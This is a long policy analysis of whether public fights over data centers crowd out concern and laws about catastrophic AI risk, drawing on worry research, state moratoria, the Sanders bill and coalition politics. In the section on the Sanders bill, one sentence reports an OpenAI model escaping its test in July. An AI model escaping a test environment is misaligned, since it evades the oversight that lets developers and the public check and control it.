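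Ratings also don't measure which worry a person would act on. Suppose a voter rates their worry about an AI catastrophe at 6 out of 10 and about higher power bills at 5. After a month of news about data centers, the first rating is still 6, but the second has risen to 8. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would correctly find no distraction, because worry about a catastrophe hasn't fallen. But if the voter calls a senator's office only once this year, the call will now probably be about bills.

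Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies asked people to rank harms and gave them a petition for responsible AI development to support or sign. Study 2 also asked about support for AI policies. But the article evaluates distraction using only capability, likelihood and impact. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) interpret the experiments in a similarly limited way in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They take the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda.

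No newer randomized study seems to have tested whether concern about one AI harm displaces concern about another. Kestin and Soares also asked their Harvard audience how high a priority reducing AI's existential risk should be, and people rated it higher after the talk. But they asked only about existential risk, so nobody knows whether the audience left the talk less concerned about anything else.

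An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest to testing whether worry about AI's energy use reduces fear of an AI catastrophe. Reading that AI's electricity use could rival a whole country's made Americans more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. If worry about energy had displaced worry about AI's other effects, they should have become less pessimistic. But people can expect AI to be bad for humanity without expecting it to kill anyone, so the result only suggests that fear of a catastrophe would have risen too.

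### Making people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring action by asking 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

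Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, whose scores varied least from message to message. Existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message as very compelling, but it only measures how the messages compare with each other. If a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, the scores must add up to zero, and some theme will come last even if all 18 messages are very compelling. The test can therefore help a campaigner choose a single message for a leaflet. It can't show whether reading about jobs makes someone less worried about extinction, because it never measured how worried anyone was.

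Messages about existential risk scored low, but messages about another catastrophic risk, AI helping somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues think that current worries about global security raised those scores. Or people may find mass death easier to take seriously when the cause is familiar, which would fit the researchers' explanation of why extinction warnings fail.

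With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can change the ranking. A line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, since many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so the winning theme may not produce the most petitions.

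The researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, have an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which does research to find groups who will take action on AI, and their paper recommends the strategy that the message test supports. But extinction warnings had moved the researchers themselves, so they also had some reason to hope the warnings would work on others. It would still be worth having researchers who aren't running a campaign repeat the test.

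Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches bear more directly on whether one worry leads to another. In August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" rose around the same time. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from mobilization, in which a story about a present harm leads a few people to look up a much larger one. But searches for extinction started from a very low level, and the data don't show whether the same people made both kinds of search. Trippenbach and colleagues call the evidence "illustrative but limited".

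### The finite pool of worry

The best-known theory of competing worries comes from research on climate change. The psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much, so becoming more worried about one risk makes them less worried about others. Weber wanted people to be more alarmed about global warming, but warned in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006) that this alarm could reduce their concern about other risks.

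*What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) describes the original evidence, an experiment with farmers in Argentina. James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber gave the farmers two versions of a decision about which crops to plant and how to grow them. Only the second included a forecast of unfavorable weather for the coming season. In both versions, the farmers rated their worry about the climate, national politics, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, their worry about the climate went up and their worry about politics went down, although Argentine politics had not changed.

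Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises* that this demonstration involved only 14 people. A couple of unusual answers could have made a large difference to its apparently clear result.

Weber also cites polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem was 47% in both 2006 and April 2008, then fell to 35% by October 2009, after the financial crisis had begun. A finite pool of worry would explain the drop, since people losing their jobs had something more pressing to worry about. But Ekinci and Van Lange note that politicians were also changing what they told voters about the climate in those years, and a poll can't separate the two causes.

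Weber's description of the theory combined attention and worry, which may behave differently. Explaining an earlier dip in climate concern after the September 11 attacks, Weber said, "We only have so much attention and worry to go around" (Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*). Attention is limited because someone reading about terrorism isn't reading about the climate at the same moment. Worry isn't necessarily limited in this way, since a parent can go a whole day without thinking about a child's illness and be just as worried when somebody asks.

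### What the pandemic did to worry about the climate

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers measure the two separately, because a major new threat appeared within weeks. If people have a finite pool of worry, their concern about the climate should have dropped.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. The average answer didn't change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family," it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. More people chose climate change (55%) than COVID-19 (33%) as the bigger threat to the future of the world.

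Attention to climate change, however, fell during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that the number of times Facebook users in the United States shared links about climate change dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

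A larger project in the United States, Italy and China found the same split. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Their conclusion is more persuasive because Weber was one of the researchers.

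*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster from the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), used 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about the climate tended to increase too, which the poster summarizes as "worry begets worry".

In a 1983 study, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who came to see one threat as riskier could come to see other threats as riskier too. Researchers now call this affect generalization. If people respond to AI this way, someone frightened by a story about air pollution might become more afraid of runaway AI without seeing any logical connection between the two.

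Most of the pandemic evidence is correlational, and something else, such as a worrying month of news, could have raised both worries. Ekinci and Van Lange therefore ran an experiment. In May 2021 they randomly assigned 402 people in Britain to read about either the threat of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 became more anxious, but were neither more nor less willing to act on climate change. A second experiment found the same for willingness to help refugees. By then, however, everyone in Britain had lived with the pandemic for over a year, and one more article about it may not have been enough to use up any finite pool of worry.

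The finite pool hypothesis still has some support. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what troubles young people, describes the evidence as mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

### From the climate to AI

These studies suggest that a fight over a data center would more easily distract people from catastrophic risk than make them less afraid of it. They may not apply to AI, for two reasons.

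One is that climate change is an old worry. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worries. In their sample, people who had heard about the Australian wildfires or the youth climate strikes had not changed their views of how serious climate change was any more than people who hadn't. Opinions that didn't change after fires and mass protests are unlikely to change because of a pandemic, whether or not the mind has a fixed capacity for worry. Opinions about AI are much less settled, as the recent rise in concern about its environmental impact and the Harvard event suggest, and worries that rise so easily may also be easier to displace.

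The other is that COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, while a data center's water use and a model's dangers are both about AI. In Sisco and colleagues' data, attention to COVID-19 on Twitter and in the news was associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more attention to the economy and unemployment. The pandemic was causing the economic trouble, so stories often covered both. News about data centers could either raise or lower attention to catastrophic risk. A report on a town's water supply can leave out superintelligence, but one on why a company wants such a huge data center might well mention it.

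### Some worries may push harder than others

One worry may displace another without the reverse being true. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, looked for such lopsided effects in polls from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Sotis used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists developed to describe how populations of predators and prey affect each other. For two worries, they can take this form:

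growth rate of worry A = a + b × worry A + c × worry B

growth rate of worry B = d + e × worry B + f × worry A

The number *c* measures how worry B affects worry A, and *f* measures how A affects B. If both are negative, each worry reduces the other, and if both are positive, each increases the other. If *c* is negative and *f* is positive, A increases B while B reduces A.

Sotis often found that two worries affected each other differently. When Europeans became more concerned about the economy, their concern about the environment tended to fall, but when they became more concerned about the environment, their concern about the economy often rose. Sotis proposes a "pyramid of worries", with basic ones such as the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where other worries can most easily displace it.

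Nobody has placed AI's harms in such a pyramid, but economic worries such as power bills and jobs would presumably be near the bottom. Extinction is remote and abstract, so it would probably be even higher than the environment. If so, Hoes and Gilardi tested the least likely kind of displacement, in which a worry at the top pushes out worries lower down. We would learn very little from their result about whether a campaign over electricity bills reduces concern about extinction.

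This is only a reason for doubt. Sotis studied whole countries over several years, during which people's actual finances changed, and a rise in unemployment is a far bigger event than a proposal for a data center. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment and the Google searches both suggest instead that worries about AI grow together.

### Doing one thing and stopping

People's willingness to act on their worry might run out even if the worry itself doesn't. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk take one step to reduce it and then stop, because that step makes them feel less vulnerable. Farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, protect themselves against falling prices, or lobby the government for help, but hardly ever did more than one of these. In later research by Hansen, Marx and Weber, farmers who could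 store grain were less likely to irrigate their land or buy crop insurance.

A farmer with a full silo has less need for insurance, so skipping it may be sensible rather than a sign of bias. The bias would be more worrying in the case of AI, because the first step often does nothing about the larger danger. A family that gives up chatbots to save water, or votes to keep a data center out of town, has not made advanced AI any safer but may feel it has done its part.

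However, Weber's farmers were mostly making private decisions about their own land. Someone who signs a petition against a data center usually ends up on a mailing list, and the organizers will soon ask for something else.

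## Whether data center politics displaces laws on advanced AI

Even if people can worry about many AI harms at once, legislators have limited time in session. They may spend it on data centers and never get to regulating the models that run inside them. Or, as Masley fears, they may pass a data center moratorium, take credit for acting on AI and see no reason to do more. The laws and elections of 2025 and 2026 show few signs of either, although the Congress elected in November has yet to meet.

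### When a small measure replaces a big one

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu argued that an issue can gain public attention only as others lose it. Zhu compared news coverage and polls about the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit, and found that the issues gained attention partly by drawing it from each other. But such polls usually ask people to name the country's most important problem, so someone who names the war can't also name the deficit, even if the deficit worries them as much as ever. Data centers and dangerous AI models may not compete in such polls, since a pollster would probably record both answers as "AI".

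Research on climate policy comes closer to Masley's fear. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also back a "nudge" that signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The nudge would have cut emissions much less than the tax, but it seemed like a cheap solution. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

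Werfel (2017), in *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked some of them to begin by listing the ways they had saved energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those people were less likely to support a higher carbon tax, and the effect was larger among those who had done more to save energy. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating Spillover*, found that drawing attention to people's own green behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

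A moratorium could work like the nudge if voters who want the government to act on AI see it as enough. But people had a motive to believe the nudge was enough, because a carbon tax would have cost them money. A law that makes AI companies test their models would cost most voters little or nothing, so they have less reason to hope that a moratorium makes such a law unnecessary. Politicians may have more reason, since the companies would lobby them over the law.

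Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI, though it would be fairly easy. Researchers could tell one group that their state had just banned new data centers, tell a second group the same thing but add that the ban doesn't affect how companies test their models, and tell a third group nothing. They could then ask everyone whether the state should require safety tests for advanced models. If the ban reduced support only in the first group, campaigners could avoid the problem by being honest about what a moratorium does.

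### Which laws came first

| Date | Measure | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Advanced models |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Advanced models |
| March 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce their moratorium bill | Both |
| April 2026 | Maine's governor vetoes a statewide moratorium | Data centers |
| June 2026 | US government makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Advanced models |
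| July 2026 | New York's governor imposes a moratorium | Data centers |
| August–September 2026 | Texas pauses grid approvals, then permits | Data centers |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil their superintelligence bill | Advanced models |
| November 2026 | Voters side against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures | Data centers |

The two state laws on advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law before any state had a data center moratorium, so the moratoria can't have delayed them and the later fights can't have helped them pass. SB 53, by State Senator Scott Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act has similar requirements.

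Most data center moratoria come from towns and counties, which couldn't have passed a law on advanced models. Data center bills can therefore compete with AI bills for legislative time only in state legislatures and Congress. The newsletter Debate Arguments cites a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First in which 54 of at least 63 local attempts at a moratorium had succeeded. In May 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt data center, and the board unanimously approved a six-month ban.

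Some local governments can't enforce a pause on construction. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that they had no legal authority to impose one. Hill County approved a moratorium in May and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

The strongest federal action on advanced models in 2026 didn't use Congress's time either, and it came from an administration that strongly supported building data centers. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models because of what they could do in cybersecurity, as Masley mentions. The Commerce Department used export controls and let the models return on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*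 (2026).

Some members of Congress sponsor both kinds of bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program. Five months later they introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centers bring their own power so that other customers don't pay for it, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Sanders took up the issues in the opposite order, proposing a data center moratorium in March and a ban on superintelligence in September. Credit for a first AI bill didn't stop these three from writing another. But they are unusually committed to the subject, and Masley's argument is mostly about less committed politicians.

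### New York

New York is the best state to look for displacement because it has both a law on advanced models and a statewide moratorium. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the law, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. About seven weeks later, on February 6, 2026, two other senators introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium on data center permits, according to the Center for Earth Ethics' *New York Weighs Moratorium on New Data Centers*. They argued that data center growth was incompatible with the state's climate commitments.

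A shorter version, which would stop certain permits for one year, passed on June 4 by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The sponsor's announcement lists environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, and labor protections, but nothing about what models can do (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

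So New York was still willing to act on AI after passing a law on advanced models. Masley fears the opposite order, in which the moratorium comes first. The moratorium may still have displaced other work, because the legislature passed it in the last hours of its 2026 session, when time is scarcest, and might otherwise have used some of those hours to strengthen the RAISE Act. To find out, researchers would have to follow every bill on advanced models pending that spring and ask its sponsors why it stalled.

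New York's data center policy is a better example of a small measure standing in for a larger one. The legislature's bill covered data centers using 20 megawatts or more. Hochul's office called it complicated, and in July she issued an executive order that starts at 50 megawatts, leaving the bill unsigned for now (Quartz (2026)). The order tells the state's environmental agency to pause its review of incomplete permit applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so developers with complete applications could presumably continue. Hochul got credit for the country's first statewide moratorium without accepting the legislature's broader moratorium.

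The order also carried little political risk. Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* that there was little for it to disrupt. But by May 2026 developers had asked the operator of New York's grid to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, faced more political risk in April, because her state's bill would have stopped a project that the town of Jay wanted. Mills vetoed the bill and said she would have signed it with an exemption for Jay, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

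### What the Sanders bill would require

The clearest attempt to make a moratorium lead to a law on advanced models is Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The conditions for lifting its ban are broad. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that do all of the following:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity"
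- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect

One of the laws would also have to state explicitly that it ends the moratorium. A deal that only protected wells and power bills would therefore not meet the conditions. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a majority willing to settle for cheaper electricity could repeal the moratorium.

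The bill's findings focus on jobs and catastrophe. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and don't mention water. But the quarterly reports that the bill requires on each data center would cover its water use, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, among other things. They would not cover the models that companies train there, so the government would learn very little about advanced AI from them.

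The approval process also has a gap, because a company needs approval only to release a product, and the OpenAI model that escaped its test in July had not been released. A law that met all the bill's conditions might not have prevented that escape.

When Sanders announced the bill, a superforecaster quoted by Understanding AI put its chances of passing at "less than zero". The midterm elections improved its chances, but President Trump can still veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

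### From thirtieth place to the midterms

In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to voters but was rising faster than any other, according to the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research. In an NBC News exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

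These figures don't show that AI went from near the bottom of the list to the top, because people ranking issues have to put some above others, while exit poll respondents could call AI, prices, health care and immigration all major factors. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many people were thinking of dangerous models and how many of their electricity bills.

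The 41 local ballot measures in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, were about buildings. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua, banned data centers outright. Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two commissioners, who had backed a billion-dollar Meta project. The only result that favored the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

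In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott placed limited restrictions on data centers but still lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned on a full moratorium. On August 3 he told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator to approve no more data centers until they had audited every project waiting to connect to the grid, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). The order exempted projects with their own power. The state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle," TechSpot reports. In September Abbott went further and told the environmental regulator to halt permits.

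If small measures reliably satisfied voters, Abbott's two pauses should have helped him more, though voters may have doubted that he meant them after he had courted the industry for years. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, called for a moratorium and won reelection in a very bad year for her party. Neither case shows how data center measures affect demand for laws on AI models. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislature could pass all of these without regulating advanced AI.

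It is also unclear how many seats the issue decided. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose. Democrats took both chambers of Congress in the same election, so if those lawmakers were mostly Republicans in close races, many would have lost regardless of their views on data centers.

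Since the election, Democrats have talked about both AI systems and data centers. They are preparing bills on both, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that one proposal would require independent testing of advanced AI. Leading House Democrats have also called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

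A senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)). Such a committee could matter more than any single bill, because bills on advanced models would no longer have to compete with every other subject for hearings. They would still compete with data center bills if the committee handled both.

David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI development itself, not just local bans. He cites polls in which most Americans favor a pause, but a pause wasn't on the ballot. His better evidence is how politicians have responded to the result. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that the Democrats' first priority should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. She probably wouldn't have chosen that priority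 if she thought voters cared only about wells and power bills.

The midterms seem to have moved both data centers and advanced AI up the agenda. But hearings and bills are easier to produce than laws, and Democrats will have to choose between the two subjects when they negotiate with the White House. In November Hawley urged Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their Senate majority. If some Republicans will vote for a pause on construction but not for tests of advanced models, Democratic leaders may accept the pause alone, which would be the clearest case so far of data center politics displacing laws on advanced AI.

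### Measuring the competition for attention

Erich Grunewald's 2023 forum post *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* offers a way to measure displacement. To test whether that year's extinction warnings had taken attention away from present harms, Grunewald looked at new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who write about present harms, and funding for groups that work on them. Grunewald also considered, as a precedent, whether concern about climate change had reduced attention to other environmental problems. None of this suggested much distraction.

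The same measures could test the reverse, whether data centers distract from catastrophic risk. Some evidence already exists. Earlier AI safety protests in the United States drew about 25 people, according to Understanding AI, while one in San Francisco in March 2026 drew 200, as opposition to data centers was booming. Sanders and Casar's bill came six months later. The movement to restrain advanced AI has grown, though the fights over data centers have grown much faster.

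Totals like these can't show whether the movement would have grown faster without the data center fights, but comparing places would help. Suppose that legislators from districts with a data center fight sponsored 10 bills on advanced models in the year before the fights began and 16 in the year after, while legislators from similar districts without a fight went from 10 to 20. The smaller increase in districts with a fight would suggest that the fights crowded out bills on advanced models. If the second group had gone from 10 to only 12, the comparison would suggest that the fights mobilized legislators to sponsor more of these bills.

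A researcher would also have to read the bills to see what they cover. *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes a rise in AI legislation in June to voters worried about their own communities. If most of those bills were about electricity rates, counting them as AI bills would overstate mobilization on AI.

### How long a ban would delay advanced AI

Whether displacement matters depends on how much moratoria do about catastrophic risk by themselves. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, on the assumption that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't reproduce the calculation, but a simple formula can produce a similar number:

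delay = length of ban × share of new training capacity blocked × share of progress that depends on new capacity

An average state would get a fiftieth, or 2%, of the country's new data center capacity. Few sites train the most capable models, so suppose the state's share of new training capacity is a tenth of that, or 0.2%. Better algorithms and data also drive progress, so suppose 40% of progress depends on new capacity. A year has 8,760 hours, so halting the state's new data centers for a year would delay progress by 8,760 × 0.002 × 0.4, or about seven hours.

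The last two inputs are guesses, so the answer is no more reliable than they are. The formula is more useful for showing how the answer changes as the ban expands. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned American capacity.

| One-year ban | Share of new training capacity blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average state | 0.2% | 7 hours |
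| Average state, half the capacity moves elsewhere | 0.1% | 3.5 hours |
| States with 45% of planned capacity | 45% | 66 days |
| The same states, half the capacity moves elsewhere | 22.5% | 33 days |
| Whole country | 100% | 146 days |

As Masley says, the assumption that no projects move is unrealistic for a single state. After opposition in Memphis, one developer moved a project across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Another developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. So even seven hours is probably too high for a typical state.

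This estimate could be far too low for Texas, which is not a typical state. Stanciuc's list of sites under construction there includes a 1,820-megawatt Stargate site and a 6,400-megawatt site that would mostly serve Anthropic. A ban that stopped either one might block several percent of the country's new training capacity, though a ban only on new permits might not affect them. The 45% figure is the share of capacity in states that may restrict data centers, but some of those states will do nothing, and others will exempt projects already under way, as Maine's governor wanted to.

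A shortage of computers may also change how companies use the ones they have. Masley expects companies to prioritize their training runs over ordinary users. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that scarcity should instead push companies to train less, because existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses and serving customers brings in the revenue. They add that each company now trains expensive models mainly because its rivals do, and that a shortage affecting everyone would weaken this pressure.

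Masley's prediction seems more likely than MacCarthy and Klaus's, at least for the companies with the most money. A company that thinks the next model will win the market has a strong reason to give up some revenue now, and a shortage makes a lead more valuable because rivals will find it harder to catch up. MacCarthy and Klaus's view that current models are good enough is also hard to reconcile with how quickly models are taking on longer tasks. If they are right, however, moratoria would slow advanced AI by more than the formula implies.

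An early test of Karpf's hope that local fights would burst the AI bubble was inconclusive. About $3 trillion of stock market value disappeared in early November, and Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. But investors had reason to worry regardless of what happened in Ohio. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks had been falling since October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

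The national ban in the Sanders bill would stop work on half-built sites, because it says construction may not "commence or proceed", and it would forbid upgrades to existing ones. The bill would also partly address the relocation problem by banning exports of AI hardware to data centers in any country without comparable laws. Masley has said this combination might be good policy. Companies could still train new models on the computers they already have, and China could keep making its own chips. By the formula's rough estimate, each year of the ban would delay American progress by about five months. That delay would reduce the risk only if somebody used the time to make advanced AI safer.

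State and local bans could make advanced AI harder to oversee. Masley notes that the most capable models currently need a few enormous sites, which are easy to find. A company that can't build a data center above 25 megawatts in one town or 50 in New York may spread its computers over many smaller buildings, or put them in countries where American regulators have no authority. The Sanders bill partly addresses this by treating connected sites under the same owner as one data center and by covering any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", however little power it uses.

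Krueger would regulate chips instead of data centers. The plan, written with 26 other researchers, is to stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved models. Even if a company hid some of the new chips, it couldn't use them to train a more capable model. The researchers think governments could find and control more than 99.9% of the chips that already exist, but that estimate is optimistic and comes from people who want the plan to work. A county that has just banned data centers can do nothing to carry out the plan.

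## Whether groups with different fears of AI can work together

Researchers who want governments to control the world's supply of chips have few voters behind them, and a county can't control that supply. The researchers and the county's residents could use each other's help, even if the residents think AI is useless and the researchers think it could kill everyone. Since 2024, people with very different fears of AI have lobbied, marched, sued and signed statements together. They have agreed much more easily on stopping something than on what should happen next.

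### Two accounts of coalitions

The political scientist Paul Sabatier, who set out his "advocacy coalition framework" in 1988, thought that allies stay together because they share beliefs. He sorted beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets or governments, and they hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, including how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should have the power to deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the size of a fine, and people compromise on them fairly easily. Sabatier expected people who share policy core beliefs to work together for a decade or more, while people with only a short-term interest in common might cooperate for a while and then stop.

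In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a very different kind of alliance. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same bans because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who did.

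People usually mention "bootleggers and Baptists" to accuse somebody of profiteering. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI executives were the bootleggers, hiding behind people who sincerely feared extinction. But water campaigners and safety researchers don't make money from a data center ban, so Yandle's story fits them only in that they back the same rule for different reasons. A company that already has plenty of data centers and doesn't want its rivals to build any would be the closest thing to a bootlegger.

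A belief about whether AI is weak or powerful looks like a policy core belief, because it determines what people think the problem is. Sabatier's account therefore predicts that people who think AI is useless may vote with people who think it is dangerously capable, but won't form a lasting coalition with them. Yandle's account allows the two groups to get a law passed together even if they think each other foolish. The alliance should last until someone offers a rule that satisfies only one group.

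The two predictions are closer if the allies share another core belief. Someone who considers chatbots junk and someone who fears superintelligence may both think that a few companies are imposing risks on everybody else and elected governments should stop them. If they care more about that than about what AI can do, Sabatier would expect them to work together.

### Stopping things together

The clearest success came on July 1, 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Child safety campaigners, Republican governors, state attorneys general, musicians and AI safety groups had all opposed the ban. They didn't need to agree about AI's abilities, because the ban threatened both laws on deepfakes and laws on advanced models. The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once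 it was clearly going to fail.

Later attempts to revive the ban brought the critics' arguments closer together. The head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, called such an exemption for the AI industry "nothing less than corporate welfare" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). People who think extinction warnings are a distraction from corporate power could make the same objection.

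The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had already supported a bill about another group's main worry. Understanding AI reports that in 2024 the union endorsed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill didn't address studios copying actors' faces or voices, and the union had already won control over such copies and payment for them in its 2023 strike, so it had little to gain directly. It may have wanted allies for later fights, or its leaders may simply have thought the bill was a good idea.

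In March 2026, a much broader group of more than 40 organizations and 90 individuals signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (Intelligibberish, *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree*, 2026). The declaration followed a conference in New Orleans with a secret guest list. The signers included Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. Conservatives who don't want to share a platform with Rice can organize through their own groups, such as Humans First.

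Signing a declaration doesn't commit an organization to much. Within weeks of the AFL-CIO's signature, the labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that he didn't think "there would be a clear answer" if someone asked the federation's head what should happen with AI policy.

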